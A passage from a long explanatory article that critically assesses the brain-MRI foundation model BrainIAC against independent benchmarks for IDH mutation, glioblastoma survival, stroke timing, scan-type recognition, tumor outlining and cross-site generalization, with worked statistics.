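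With so few positive cases, a single patient can also noticeably change the AUC. The AUC compares every mutated patient with every wildtype patient, which makes 19 × 73 = 1,387 pairs. Each mutated patient appears in 73 of them, or 5.3 percent, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the AUC by 0.053.

| Encoder (frozen) | AUC with 36 training patients | AUC with 360 training patients |
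|---|---|---|
| BrainDINO | 0.858 | 0.901 |
| BrainMVP | 0.682 | 0.819 |
| BM-MAE | 0.603 | 0.633 |
| BrainIAC | 0.580 | 0.583 |
| DINOv3 | 0.512 | 0.478 |

By the same approximation as before, BrainIAC's 0.583 has a 95 percent range of about 0.43 to 0.73, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. The approximation gives BrainDINO a range of about 0.81 to 1.00, wider than the 0.840 to 0.949 that Wu and colleagues report. Even this wider range doesn't overlap with BrainIAC's, so BrainDINO's lead over BrainIAC on these patients is very unlikely to be due to chance. BrainDINO's lead over BrainMVP was not statistically significant.

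Training on ten times as many labels barely changed BrainIAC's score. BrainDINO's score fell to 0.813 when it trained on 40 to 60 percent of the patients, then rose again with more. More labels shouldn't make a model worse, so a swing of that size is probably noise.

### Why the results for BrainIAC disagree

| Test | Patients | BrainIAC's AUC | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | UCSF-PDGM | 0.583 | 0.901 (BrainDINO) |
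| Gulluk and colleagues | UCSF-PDGM and UPENN-GBM | 0.805 | 0.937 (BrainG3N) |
| Hollet and colleagues | Four collections, tested separately | Last or near last | 0.92 (TabPFN) |
| Yu and colleagues | UCSF-PDGM | Not significantly different | Transformer trained to outline brain regions |

The choice of patients explains part of the gap between 0.583 and 0.805. Gulluk and colleagues combined two collections with very different shares of mutated patients. By Hollet and colleagues' counts, UCSF-PDGM supplied about 104 of the 120 mutated patients but only about 390 of the 889 wildtype patients. A model that could identify only which collection a scan came from would therefore reach an AUC of about 0.71. The collection is easy to identify, since a linear probe on BrainG3N's features did so from contrast-enhanced T1 scans almost without error.

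Suppose BrainIAC's probe ranked every UCSF-PDGM patient above every UPENN-GBM patient. It would then correctly rank the pairs that match a mutated UCSF-PDGM patient with a wildtype UPENN-GBM patient, which make up about 49 percent of all pairs. To reach an overall AUC of 0.805, it would need an AUC of only 0.70 within each collection. That is inside the range of 0.43 to 0.73 for Wu and colleagues' test, so the two results may not conflict.

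The other models compared with BrainIAC could have used the same shortcut, so it can't explain why BrainG3N came first. In that comparison, BrainSegFounder scored 0.780 and MedicalNet 0.636. As in the brain-age test, BrainG3N's pretraining had included scans from the test collections.

The studies also trained the added part differently. Wu and colleagues used one learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) for every encoder, and Hollet and colleagues chose among three. Gulluk and colleagues used a standard logistic regression program, which needs no learning rate, and BrainIAC did best there. As with brain age, this suggests that BrainIAC's features contain some information about IDH that a badly tuned probe misses.

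The studies also differed in smaller ways. Wu and colleagues averaged the features of a patient's two scans instead of joining them, which discards some of the differences between the scans. Gulluk and colleagues used only the contrast-enhanced T1 scan.

Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between the models, but their test was too small to find one. It had 106 scans, and the collection has about four scans per person, so the test covered roughly 27 people. If a fifth of them had the mutation, that would be five or six patients. With so few, the margin of error on an AUC of 0.85 would be about 0.2 either way, so the test could miss a gap as large as the one between TabPFN and a mediocre encoder.

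Their linear model performed about as well as the networks on this task, even though its 178 measurements describe normal brain regions and not the tumor. Brain measurements change with age, so the model may have been predicting the mutation from age. Comparing it with a model that uses only age would settle this, and the same comparison would be useful in every study in the table.

None of these four tests directly checks the claim by BrainIAC's developers, because they all used linear probes or other small added parts instead of fine-tuning. The benchmark does show that simple measurements of the tumor are a strong alternative if someone has outlined it first.

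### A model for several glioma markers

Li and colleagues' model, UMBIF, predicts IDH status and two other markers. One is 1p/19q codeletion, the loss of the two stretches of chromosome mentioned above, which together with an IDH mutation defines a type of glioma called oligodendroglioma. The other is methylation of MGMT, which switches off this gene for a DNA repair enzyme and so makes the tumor more vulnerable to the chemotherapy drug temozolomide.

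Li and colleagues built UMBIF from a network trained on ordinary photographs. They pretrained it on 51,029 brain scans, combining masked reconstruction with contrastive learning, then fine-tuned it for each marker on contrast-enhanced T1 scans. They report 2,312 patients, which would mean about 22 scans per patient, so the 51,029 may be a count of individual images. They compared UMBIF with other networks but not with BrainIAC.

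| Marker | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1p/19q codeletion | 0.916 | 71% | 99% |
| IDH mutation | 0.896 | 85% | 76% |
| MGMT methylation | 0.859 | 57% | 84% |

The IDH test used different collections for training and testing, which makes it harder for a model to score well by recognizing the source of a scan. The mutation was also much more common in the test scans (80 percent) than in the training scans (11 percent). One of the comparison networks labeled almost every test scan "no mutation", so it detected only 13 percent of the mutations and classified only 30 percent of the scans correctly.

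UMBIF's positive results also look more reliable than they would be in most hospitals, because a high share of the patients in the test had the mutation. In the test, 93 percent of positive results were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 48 percent would be correct in a group like UCSF-PDGM, where 21 percent of patients have the mutation.

The MGMT result is doubtful. Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.5 percent, which is impossible with a sensitivity of 57 percent and a specificity of 84 percent, because accuracy always lies between the two. Given their counts of positive and negative scans, it would be about 62 percent. Other groups have had little success with this marker. Gulluk and colleagues reached an AUC of about 0.64, and Christodoulou and colleagues saw theirs fall from 0.68 in their own test to 0.57 on treated patients from another collection.

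## Predicting survival with brain cancer and dating a stroke

Doctors test gliomas for IDH mutations and MGMT methylation partly because these markers help them estimate how long a patient will live. BrainIAC's survival task is to predict this directly from four scans. The main outside test comes from Wu and colleagues, who studied patients with glioblastoma, the most common aggressive brain tumor in adults.

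### Turning survival into a yes-or-no question

The simplest way to train a network to predict survival time is to choose a cutoff, and Wu and colleagues chose one year. They labeled patients who died within 365 days "high-risk" and those who lived longer "low-risk". The network then sorts patients into two groups, as it does when detecting a mutation, so the AUC can measure its performance.

The cutoff discards information about how long patients lived. A patient who died on day 366 gets the same label as one who died on day 2,000, but the opposite label from one who died on day 364.

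It also can't label every patient. If a patient moves away after 250 days, doctors know that the patient lived at least that long, but not whether they reached a year. Statisticians call such a patient censored. Researchers often leave these patients out, which makes survival look worse than it was, because patients known to have died early are still counted.

A Kaplan–Meier curve avoids this problem by counting each patient for as long as doctors followed them. It shows the estimated share of patients still alive at each point in time. Here is an example with five patients:

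| Day | Event | Patients followed until then | Curve afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Death | 5 | 80% |
| 200 | Death | 4 | 60% |
| 250 | Lost to follow-up | 3 | 60% |
| 400 | Death | 2 | 30% |
| 600 | Alive when the study ends | 1 | 30% |

At each death, the curve falls by the share of the remaining patients who died. On day 400, one of the two remaining patients dies, so the curve falls by half, from 60 to 30 percent. The median survival is 400 days, when the curve first drops below 50 percent. Estimated one-year survival is 60 percent, but leaving out the patient lost on day 250 would give two survivors out of four, or 50 percent.

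To test a model, researchers split patients into two groups by predicted risk and draw a survival curve for each. The log-rank test checks whether the gap between the curves could be due to chance. Suppose 30 low-risk and 20 high-risk patients are alive and in the study just before one of them dies. If risk were equal, the chance that this patient came from the high-risk group would be 20 / 50 = 0.4. The test adds up these chances over all the deaths in the study to get the expected number of high-risk deaths, then compares it with the actual number.

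A network can also learn from survival times without a cutoff. Wu and colleagues used a Cox model, in which the network gives each patient a risk score h. For each patient i who dies, the loss is

loss(i) = −log [ exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over everyone still being followed at that time, including patient i. The formula closely resembles SimCLR's loss, but here the network has to pick out the patient who died instead of the matching scan. If three patients remain, with scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the first one dies, the fraction is 2.72 / 4.72 = 0.58. Censored patients count in the sum until doctors lose track of them.

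### What doctors already know

A scan helps predict survival only if it adds to what doctors already know. *Radiomics Outperforms Conventional Tumor Volume in Prognostic Stratification Across Independent Glioma Cohorts* (2026) treats age, tumor grade, IDH status and MGMT methylation as the key clinical facts to account for. Younger patients tend to live longer, as do those with a lower-grade tumor, an IDH mutation or a methylated MGMT gene. Patients also usually live longer when surgeons can remove most of the tumor. In *Clinical measures, radiomics, and genomics offer synergistic value in AI-based prediction* (2022), Fathi Kazerooni, Saxena and colleagues found that clinical measures, imaging and genetic data complement one another in predicting survival with glioblastoma.

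Wu and colleagues used UPENN-GBM, a dataset of glioblastoma patients treated at the University of Pennsylvania between 2006 and 2018. *The University of Pennsylvania glioblastoma (UPenn-GBM) cohort* (Bakas, Sako and colleagues, 2022) describes 611 patients scanned before surgery. Surgeons removed at least 90 percent of the tumor in 362 of them and less in 211. MGMT status is known for 317 patients, of whom 140 have the methylated form.

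Predicting survival is harder in this group than among glioma patients in general. All the patients have the same aggressive type of tumor, and very few have an IDH mutation, so grade and IDH status hardly distinguish them. Of the remaining factors, a scan gives a good indication only of age. Gulluk and colleagues found that MGMT status barely shows on MRI. A preoperative scan can't show how much tumor the surgeon will remove, although the tumor's size and position affect how much can be removed.

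### The UPENN-GBM test

Wu and colleagues trained on 482 patients and tested on 121, of whom 68 lived longer than a year and 53 did not. They froze all the encoders. For the Kaplan–Meier curves, they split the patients at the median Cox score in the training set.

| Encoder | AUC with 48 training patients | AUC with 482 training patients | Significant gap between risk groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainDINO | 0.589 | 0.683 | With every amount of training data |
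| DINOv3 | 0.548 | 0.614 | Only with 40% and 100% of the data |
| BrainMVP | 0.542 | 0.590 | Not consistently |
| BrainIAC | 0.591 | 0.576 | Never |
| BM-MAE | 0.599 | 0.546 | Never |

BrainIAC performed about as well as the best models when labels were scarce, but it did not improve with ten times as many. By the approximation used for the earlier tests, its AUC of 0.576 has a 95 percent range of about 0.47 to 0.68, which includes 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing. BrainDINO's AUC was 0.683, with a range of about 0.59 to 0.78, and Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between the models.

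They give a much narrower interval for BrainDINO, 0.662 to 0.704. That is implausibly narrow for 121 patients if it is meant to show how much the result could vary with a different group of patients. It also fits poorly with their own finding that the gap of 0.107 between BrainDINO and BrainIAC was not significant.

Even BrainDINO's score would change a doctor's estimate only a little. About 44 percent of the test patients died within a year, so a doctor could assume that risk without any scan. By the same conversion as for cognitive impairment, BrainDINO's AUC of 0.683 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 63 percent. Given that death rate, 57 percent of the patients flagged as high-risk would die within the year. With BrainIAC's AUC, the figure would be 49 percent, hardly more than the rate for all patients.

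The Kaplan–Meier results look more decisive. With a fifth of the training data, BrainDINO's low-risk group had a median survival of 439 days and its high-risk group 235 days. But the results for different amounts of training data all come from the same test patients, so they aren't independent confirmation of one another. Also, one model isn't necessarily better than another because its result is significant and the other's isn't.

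The test group for the survival curves was also small, with 106 patients and 50 recorded deaths. By a standard formula, a log-rank test with 50 deaths and two equal groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if one group dies at about 2.2 times the rate of the other. BrainIAC could therefore have some ability to predict survival and still fail such a test.

The number of recorded deaths is puzzlingly low. Wu and colleagues count 289 of the 520 patients in this analysis (56 percent) as censored and describe them as lost to follow-up. That is a lot for a disease with a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent, the figure Bakas and colleagues cite. Almost exactly the same share of patients in the yes-or-no task (338 of 603) lived longer than a year, so Wu and colleagues may have coded patients who died after the first year as censored when they trained the Cox model. The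 survival curves must include later deaths, though, because the median could not otherwise be 439 days. If nearly all 106 test patients had in fact died, the log-rank test could have detected a hazard ratio of about 1.7, and BrainIAC's failure would be stronger evidence against it.

Pretraining may also have given BrainDINO a small advantage. Bakas and colleagues report that 173 UPENN-GBM cases had appeared in BraTS, a series of tumor-outlining contests. BrainDINO's pretraining data include a BraTS glioma collection from 2025. Wu and colleagues state that no test patient appeared in pretraining, but they don't describe a check for patients in both collections.

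Comparing the encoders with a prediction based on age would be more informative than testing another encoder. BrainDINO estimated age far better than BrainIAC in the same study, so its advantage on survival may come partly from recognizing older brains, and doctors already know their patients' ages. Wu and colleagues compared the encoders only with one another, so their test can't show whether any of them would improve the predictions of a simple formula based on age, surgery and MGMT status.

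A larger study also suggests that survival is hard to predict from a scan. Mamalakis and colleagues tested frozen features from their model Alcmaeon on 1,551 adults with glioma. They used the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher risk score died first. Alcmaeon scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and three other networks, not including BrainIAC, scored 0.56 to 0.58. Alcmaeon's AUCs for survival at one, two and three years were higher, at 0.72 to 0.74, partly because they ignore the order of deaths on the same side of each cutoff.

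Predicting how long patients would survive was harder still. Among patients who died, the best network's predictions were off by about 500 days on average. Median survival with glioblastoma after standard treatment is 16 to 20 months (roughly 490 to 610 days), so an error that large would make a predicted date nearly meaningless for most of these patients.

### What "time-to-stroke" means

Hall calls BrainIAC's stroke task "time-to-stroke prediction", and in the same article Kann says doctors will be able to predict stroke and dementia from routine scans. A reader could easily conclude that BrainIAC forecasts when a healthy person will have a stroke.

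The stroke task is to estimate how long before the scan a patient had a stroke. Kann's remarks about stroke, like those about dementia, described what he expected. Mass General Brigham's announcement doesn't mention stroke.

Wu and colleagues tested this task on ATLAS, a collection of brain scans from stroke patients. Liew, Lo and colleagues assembled its 1,271 T1 scans from 44 research groups in 11 countries (*A large, curated, open-source stroke neuroimaging dataset to improve lesion segmentation algorithms*, 2022). The scans range from the first 24 hours after a stroke to more than 180 days after it, and a "days post stroke" column gives the interval. Everyone in ATLAS has had a stroke and appears only once, so the collection can't be used to forecast strokes, just as OASIS-1 couldn't be used to forecast dementia.

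ATLAS was built for outlining damaged tissue, and its information on the time between stroke and scan is incomplete. Liew and colleagues released individual information for only 655 of the patients. For some of these, they know only that the scan came at least 180 days after the stroke, and for others they have no timing at all. Of the 655, 38 percent have more than one area of damage. If these areas come from strokes at different times, a single number of days can't be correct for all of them.

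### The errors on ATLAS

With 21 training scans, BrainIAC's mean absolute error was 56.2 days, BrainDINO's was 56.6 and BM-MAE's was 55.4. The differences were not significant. With all the training data, about 210 scans, BrainDINO's error fell only to 49.5 days, and BrainIAC and BM-MAE stayed close to it. BrainDINO's lowest error, 46.7 days, came with 40 percent of the data, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. DINOv3, trained on photographs, was clearly worse, with an error of 77.2 days on the full data.

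This is one of BrainIAC's better results against BrainDINO, but it doesn't show that either model is good at the task. As with brain age, Wu and colleagues don't compare the error with guessing in their main results. If the scans were spread evenly over 180 days, always guessing day 90 would be off by 45 days on average, slightly better than BrainDINO with all its training data. If they were spread evenly over a year, always guessing the middle would be off by 91 days on average, and an error of 50 days would be respectable.

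The average is also a poor measure of how well the models date recent strokes, because older strokes dominate it. Wu and colleagues trained the models on the logarithm of the number of days plus one, so mistaking day 2 for day 5 counts as much in training as mistaking day 99 for day 199. But they scored the results in days, so the first error counts as 3 and the second as 100.

Hall reports an error of 38.87 days from the developers' own test, which is lower than any of Wu and colleagues' results. Fine-tuning may have helped, but a different selection of patients could also explain the gap.

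Pretraining doesn't guarantee an improvement here, even with fine-tuning. In *A generalizable structural brain MRI foundation model via dual-priority federated pretraining*, Yu, Liu and colleagues at Peking University (2026) fine-tuned several models on ATLAS and three other tasks with numerical answers. Averaged over the four tasks, their own model's error was 12 percent lower than that of a network trained from scratch, but the average error of four models pretrained in the usual way, on pooled data, was 15 percent higher. The comparison did not include BrainIAC.

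### Could it guide treatment?

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery, and drugs can dissolve the clot. According to *Automated DWI-FLAIR mismatch assessment in stroke using DWI only* (2026), doctors have traditionally given these drugs only within 4.5 hours of onset, because later treatment carries a higher risk of bleeding. That paper reports that the onset time is unknown for 15 percent of patients, while *Quantification Beyond Binary of MR FLAIR Hyperintensity Lesions in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2026) reports about 25 percent. Many of these patients wake up with symptoms.

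Doctors already use MRI to estimate when these patients' strokes began. Diffusion-weighted imaging (DWI), which measures how freely water moves in tissue, shows the damage soon after the artery closes. The same area usually takes a few hours to become bright on FLAIR. If it is bright on DWI but not on FLAIR, the stroke probably began within the past 4.5 hours. In the randomized WAKE-UP trial, patients selected by this mismatch recovered better with the drug than without it.

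The time limits have also loosened. According to *Acute Ischemic Stroke in 2026*, the 2026 US guideline lets doctors consider the drugs for patients with the mismatch, and for patients up to 9 hours after onset if blood-flow scans look favorable. Recent trials suggest treatment may work up to 24 hours after onset in carefully selected patients.

An average error of 38.87 days is about 933 hours, more than 200 times the traditional limit and 39 times the longest one. BrainIAC may do better than its average on very recent strokes, but no published test shows this. More training on ATLAS wouldn't solve the problem, because ATLAS records time in days and a model can't learn from it to tell three hours from six. ATLAS also contains only T1 scans, while the established method depends on DWI and FLAIR.

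The model could be more useful in research, for example to fill in the missing dates in collections like ATLAS. Even there, an error of 50 days could cause a stroke scanned at five months to be misclassified as chronic, since Liew and colleagues set the threshold for chronic stroke at 180 days.

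## Recognizing the type of scan and outlining tumors

The answers to BrainIAC's two remaining tasks are visible in the image, unlike a patient's survival time. A radiologist can see whether a scan is T2 or FLAIR and roughly where a tumor ends, so a poor score on these tasks is hard to attribute to missing information.

### Why hospitals want automatic labels

One MRI visit produces several types of scan, and software that expects a FLAIR scan may give a meaningless answer if it gets a T2 scan. BrainIAC has this problem too, since its IDH task needs one FLAIR and one contrast-enhanced T1 scan. Wang, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating unsupervised contrastive learning framework for MRI sequences classification*, note that radiologists spend time sorting scans by hand, and that the sorting is hard to automate because scan settings aren't standardized. Researchers who assemble large datasets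 also need to know each scan's type for quality control.

Small error rates add up across a patient's scans. If a program labels 95 percent of scans correctly and its errors are independent, it labels all four of a patient's scans correctly only about 81 percent of the time.

The task is harder in some parts of the body. In *Large-scale Multi-sequence Pretraining for Generalizable MRI Analysis in Versatile Clinical Applications* (2025), the best of seven models identified only 78 percent of liver scans correctly.

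### BrainIAC's score on scan type

Wu and colleagues tested five frozen encoders on T1, contrast-enhanced T1, T2 and FLAIR scans of patients with brain tumors. They trained a small added network on up to 3,853 scans and tested it on 971.

| Encoder | Input | AUC with 10% of the labels | AUC with all the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainDINO | 2D slices | 1.000 | About 1.000 |
| DINOv3 (photographs) | 2D slices | About 1.000 | About 1.000 |
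| BM-MAE | 3D | 0.935 | 0.992 |
| BrainIAC | 3D | 0.835 | 0.960 |
| BrainMVP | 3D | 0.862 | 0.943 |

The AUC is an average over the four scan types, each compared with the other three, which makes 0.960 look better than it is. A model that recognized T2 and FLAIR perfectly but couldn't tell plain T1 from contrast-enhanced T1 would mislabel about a quarter of the scans in this test set and still reach an AUC of about 0.92. BrainIAC scored well below 0.92 with a tenth of the labels and somewhat above it with all of them.

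### Contrastive training or the 3D design?

One possible explanation is BrainIAC's contrastive pretraining, which probably encouraged the network to ignore changes in contrast, even though contrast between tissues distinguishes one MRI sequence from another. *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss* (2026) offers some indirect support. When the contrast of a scan changed, BrainIAC's frozen features stayed almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 out of a possible 1. This would be weak evidence, however, if the features of two unrelated scans were nearly as similar.

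Other results count against this explanation. BrainMVP and BM-MAE, which learned by reconstruction, also trailed the 2D models. Wang and colleagues used contrastive learning with a convolutional network and identified nine types of scan with over 95 percent accuracy.

The other possible cause is the 3D design, since all three 3D encoders did worse than both 2D ones. But a 3D network can do this task, and BrainIAC's features contain the necessary information. Gulluk and colleagues fitted linear probes to frozen 3D encoders on their 35,309 scans and got AUCs of 1.000 for BrainIAC, 1.000 for BrainSegFounder and 0.991 for MedicalNet.

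Recognizing which collection a scan came from can't explain the probe's result. In that dataset, contrast-enhanced T1 scans come only from two tumor collections, so recognizing the collection alone would identify them with an AUC of about 0.95. But every patient in those collections also has the other three types of scan. For the overall AUC to round to 1.000, the probe must have separated contrast-enhanced scans from the rest within the two collections with an AUC of at least about 0.98, assuming that each type counts equally in the average.

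The network that Wu and colleagues added to BrainIAC is the more likely cause of its low score, as with brain age and IDH mutation. Gulluk and colleagues also had about seven times as many labeled scans. The contrastive explanation may still be partly right. One untested possibility is that pretraining shrank the differences between sequences without erasing them, so that a small network learned them slowly while a well-fitted probe could still use them.

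### How doctors use tumor outlines

An outline gives the tumor's volume and shape. Yu and colleagues at Peking University list its uses as measuring how much tumor there is, planning treatment, following the patient over time and judging the response to therapy. In radiation therapy, for example, doctors need the boundary to decide where to aim the dose. Volume is also a sensitive measure of growth, because a 10 percent increase in a round tumor's diameter increases its volume by 33 percent.

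Most tests of outlining use data from the BraTS contests, which score outlines of three nested regions. The whole tumor includes the surrounding swelling, the tumor core excludes it, and the enhancing tumor is the part that takes up contrast agent. According to Wiestler, Piraud and Menze (2025), the contests have produced large, carefully prepared datasets, but researchers and hospitals have made only limited use of the winning programs.

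### From features to an outline

BrainIAC's encoder divides its input into a 6 × 6 × 6 grid of cubes and produces 768 numbers for each. The UNETR decoder has to turn this coarse grid into a decision about every voxel:

1. It starts with the last layer's output, arranged as a 6 × 6 × 6 grid.
2. It doubles the grid's resolution, so that each cell becomes eight smaller ones.
3. It adds information from an earlier layer of the encoder through a skip connection, a path that bypasses the layers in between.
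4. It repeats the doubling until the grid has 12, 24, 48 and finally 96 cells a side, and at the last stage it also adds detail from the scan itself.
5. It gives every voxel a probability of belonging to each tumor region, and a cutoff turns the probabilities into an outline.

Training usually combines two losses. One scores each voxel separately, which works poorly on its own for small tumors. If a tumor fills 1 percent of the scan, a network that marks nothing still labels 99 percent of the voxels correctly. The other loss is based on the Dice score, which would be zero for that network.

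The choice of decoder seems to matter little. *3D-EMCAD* (2026) compared five decoders on brain tumors, and their average Dice scores ranged only from 0.8345 to 0.8416. For most of them, changing how the data was split affected the score more than switching decoders did.

#### Why small lesions are hard

On the template grid assumed earlier, shrinking a scan to 96 voxels a side leaves voxels of about 9.6 cubic millimeters. A round lesion 5 millimeters across would fill only about seven of the 4,096 voxels in a cube. The encoder summarizes the whole cube in 768 numbers, which a few unusual voxels may barely affect. The skip connection from the original scan helps, but it can't restore detail lost in the resizing.

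The same error also lowers the Dice score more for a small lesion than for a large one. An outline that is 1 millimeter too wide all around scores 0.53 for a 5-millimeter lesion and 0.93 for a 40-millimeter tumor. Scores for metastases (tumors that have spread from elsewhere in the body) therefore tend to be lower than scores for gliomas, even when the outlines are equally precise in millimeters.

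### Metastases and meningiomas

Wu and colleagues' test on metastases, with only 19 outlined cases for training, bears on Mass General Brigham's claim about scarce data. The table gives the Dice scores:

| Encoder (frozen) | Whole tumor | Tumor core | Enhancing tumor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainDINO | 0.711 | 0.690 | 0.666 |
| DINOv3 | 0.580 | 0.563 | 0.461 |
| BrainMVP | 0.560 | 0.545 | 0.462 |
| BM-MAE | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.451 |
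| BrainIAC | 0.537 | 0.524 | 0.481 |

BrainIAC ranked last on the first two regions and second on the third, but the four models that trailed BrainDINO had similar scores. With all 190 training cases, BrainDINO's whole-tumor score rose to 0.778.

Wu and colleagues also tested the encoders on meningiomas, which grow from the membranes around the brain. With 800 training cases, BrainIAC scored 0.469 for the tumor core and 0.413 for the enhancing tumor, compared with 0.714 and 0.729 for BrainDINO. BrainDINO's pretraining data included 200 of the training cases, without their outlines.

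It is strange that BrainIAC did worse here than on metastases, which are typically small and scattered, although it had 42 times as many training cases. DINOv3 shows the same pattern, so part of the problem may lie in the test itself. Three details of the setup could have held BrainIAC back:

- **Four scans in one input.** BrainIAC's first layer accepts a single scan, but each patient had four. Wu and colleagues copied the layer's weights for each scan and scaled them down. If those weights then stayed frozen, the encoder in effect received an average of the four scans, in which fluid that is dark on T1 and bright on T2 partly cancels out. BrainDINO had a trainable layer that could learn a better mixture.
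- **A different scale.** BrainIAC received blocks of 96 voxels a side cut from the scan, instead of a whole brain shrunk to that size. This preserved small lesions, but each cube then covered much less tissue than in BrainIAC's usual input. Random crops during pretraining may have prepared it for this to some extent.
- **Unfinished training.** The learning rate for the three 3D models followed a schedule that falls gradually over 1,000 rounds, but training stopped after 100. By the standard formula, the learning rate was still at 91 percent of its starting value, whereas training normally ends with small adjustments.

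No published test separates these possible causes. The results are good evidence that BrainDINO works well on small amounts of data, but weaker evidence about how well BrainIAC could do with a setup designed for it.

Fine-tuning might help BrainIAC, at least by letting its first layer adapt to four scans. Fine-tuning BrainDINO made almost no difference on gliomas.

### A simpler test with one scan

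Pang and colleagues avoided combining scans by using only FLAIR. The task was to separate tumor from everything else, without dividing the tumor into regions. They froze the pretrained encoders and trained a small decoder, but trained all the weights of the network that had no pretraining.

| Model | Encoder | Dice, adult glioma | Dice, children's tumors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI-CORE | Frozen | 0.866 | 0.721 |
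| Pang and colleagues' best model | Frozen | 0.859 | 0.748 |
| From scratch | Fully trained | 0.798 | 0.684 |
| MedicalNet | Frozen | 0.738 | 0.610 |
| BrainIAC | Frozen | 0.723 | 0.577 |

The children's test had 69 training cases and 20 test cases, compared with 876 and 250 for the glioma test, so its scores are much less certain.

The network trained from scratch had an advantage over BrainIAC, whose encoder was frozen, because it could adapt all its weights to the task. But MRI-CORE's encoder was also frozen, and MRI-CORE beat the network trained from scratch on both tests. A frozen encoder can therefore support good outlines, and BrainIAC's features seem less suited to outlining than MRI-CORE's. This fits BrainIAC's pretraining, which rewarded a single summary of the whole scan and didn't require information about what was in each place. MedicalNet learned from outlines, which may explain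 its small lead over BrainIAC here.

### Does pretraining help at all?

The New York University comparison is useful because it included a strong conventional model, a U-Net. Yu and colleagues trained four networks to outline whole gliomas and tested them on 251 patients. The U-Net is a convolutional network that processes the scan at full resolution before shrinking it, and uses skip connections to pass the fine detail to its decoder. The other three networks were UNETR and the team's own two pretrained transformers, which used a UNETR-style decoder.

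With all 1,000 training patients, the U-Net scored highest, but only its lead over UNETR was clear. With a tenth of the data, both pretrained transformers beat the U-Net and UNETR.

Pretraining apparently makes up for the transformer's main weakness, its need for many examples. Yu and colleagues adapted the pretrained transformers by training the decoder and small sets of extra weights in the encoders' attention layers, rather than fully fine-tuning the encoders.

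This supports the general idea behind BrainIAC but not BrainIAC itself, because Yu and colleagues don't report a Dice score for BrainIAC, and their pretraining methods, unlike BrainIAC's, required the network to learn where things are. Their results suggest that a hospital with 100 outlined gliomas would benefit from starting with a pretrained model of this kind, while one with 1,000 could train an ordinary U-Net without losing accuracy.

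## Scans from other countries, hospitals and scanners

In its announcement, Mass General Brigham said that BrainIAC could generalize "across healthy and abnormal images", which is a claim about different kinds of brains. A hospital that wants to use the model also needs to know whether a version trained on one hospital's labeled scans works on another's. Mass General Brigham noted that scans look different from one institution to another, but didn't describe in the announcement a test at an institution that supplied no training data.

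Scans from a new hospital can make a model's predictions worse in two ways. Suppose a linear probe gives each patient a score for dementia, and the new hospital's scanner adds 0.3 to everyone's score. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but the old cutoff now flags too many people. Subtracting 0.3 from each score fixes this. If the scanner instead changes which features respond to dementia, the probe's weights are wrong and the order changes too, so subtracting the same number from every score won't fix it.

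### What differs between hospitals

Populations differ in age, for example. A model that detects dementia mainly by recognizing old brains will fail in a population where patients and healthy people are the same age.

A model may also do worse where patients are at a different stage of disease. A detector trained mostly on advanced dementia, for example, may rely on severe brain shrinkage and miss mild cases. Treatment has a similar effect, as the drop in IDH scores on treated patients showed.

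Most hospital scanners have a magnetic field of 1.5 or 3 tesla (T). A stronger field gives more signal relative to noise and changes the contrast between tissues. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) describes BraTS-Africa, a collection of scans from 1.5T scanners at six Nigerian centers. Its scans are noisier than those of a Western comparison group, and more of their voxels contain artifacts.

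Protocols, the settings a hospital chooses for each scan, also vary. Research scans often have slices 1 millimeter thick. The hospital scans used for FOMO25, a contest described below, had slices averaging about 4 to 5 millimeters thick, so a 5-millimeter lesion might appear on only one or two slices.

One possible remedy is to adapt the model to each new site. Venkatesh and colleagues did this with BrainNorm. They continued training it on scans of cognitively normal people from each new collection, then froze its weights before using it on patients.

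### A test on unseen collections

In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) tested frozen encoders on recognizing scan type, using 4,167 scans from 17 public collections. They trained a linear probe on 16 collections and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each collection in turn.

The table gives the balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers for each scan type, averaged over the types) for the ten collections with more than one type. Random guessing among the four types would score 0.25.

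| Encoder | Pretraining | Within a collection | On an unseen collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DINO | MRI, CT and PET scans of many organs | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SAM-Med3D | Outlining on CT and MRI | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| BrainFM | Brain MRI with artificial variations | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| BrainIAC | Brain MRI | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Convolutional network | None (random weights) | 0.93 | 0.49 |

On unseen collections, BrainIAC did about as well as an untrained network. In the test by Gulluk and colleagues, a linear probe on BrainIAC had recognized scan types almost perfectly, but that probe was trained and tested on scans from the same pool of collections.

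To find the cause, Luu and Tuchinov compared the average features of each scan type within each collection. In most encoders, the direction of the difference between scan types, such as T1 and FLAIR, varied between collections, so a probe fitted to some collections failed on another. Subtracting each collection's average features didn't help significantly, which rules out a simple shift like the 0.3 in the example above. They also tried four ways of removing the traces that identify a collection, but none improved the results significantly, because the same features also carried information about the scan type.

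BrainIAC was an exception. Its differences between scan types were fairly consistent in direction, about as much as 3DINO's, but small compared with the variation among scans of the same type. This fits the earlier suggestion that contrastive pretraining shrank these differences without erasing them.

The setup put BrainIAC at some disadvantage. Luu and Tuchinov shrank a box 256 millimeters wide to BrainIAC's width of 96 voxels, so each voxel covered about 19 cubic millimeters, twice the volume estimated earlier for a standard template. They also left the skull in scans that included it, although BrainIAC was trained on scans without skulls. On the five mixed-type collections that came without skulls, BrainIAC scored 0.55 and 3DINO 0.81, so the skull explains little of the gap.

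Every encoder did poorly at recognizing a person's sex in scans from a new source. BrainIAC scored 0.54 and the best encoder, SAM-Med3D, scored 0.69, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Fine-tuning might improve all these results, but Luu and Tuchinov didn't test it.

### Brain scans from Africa

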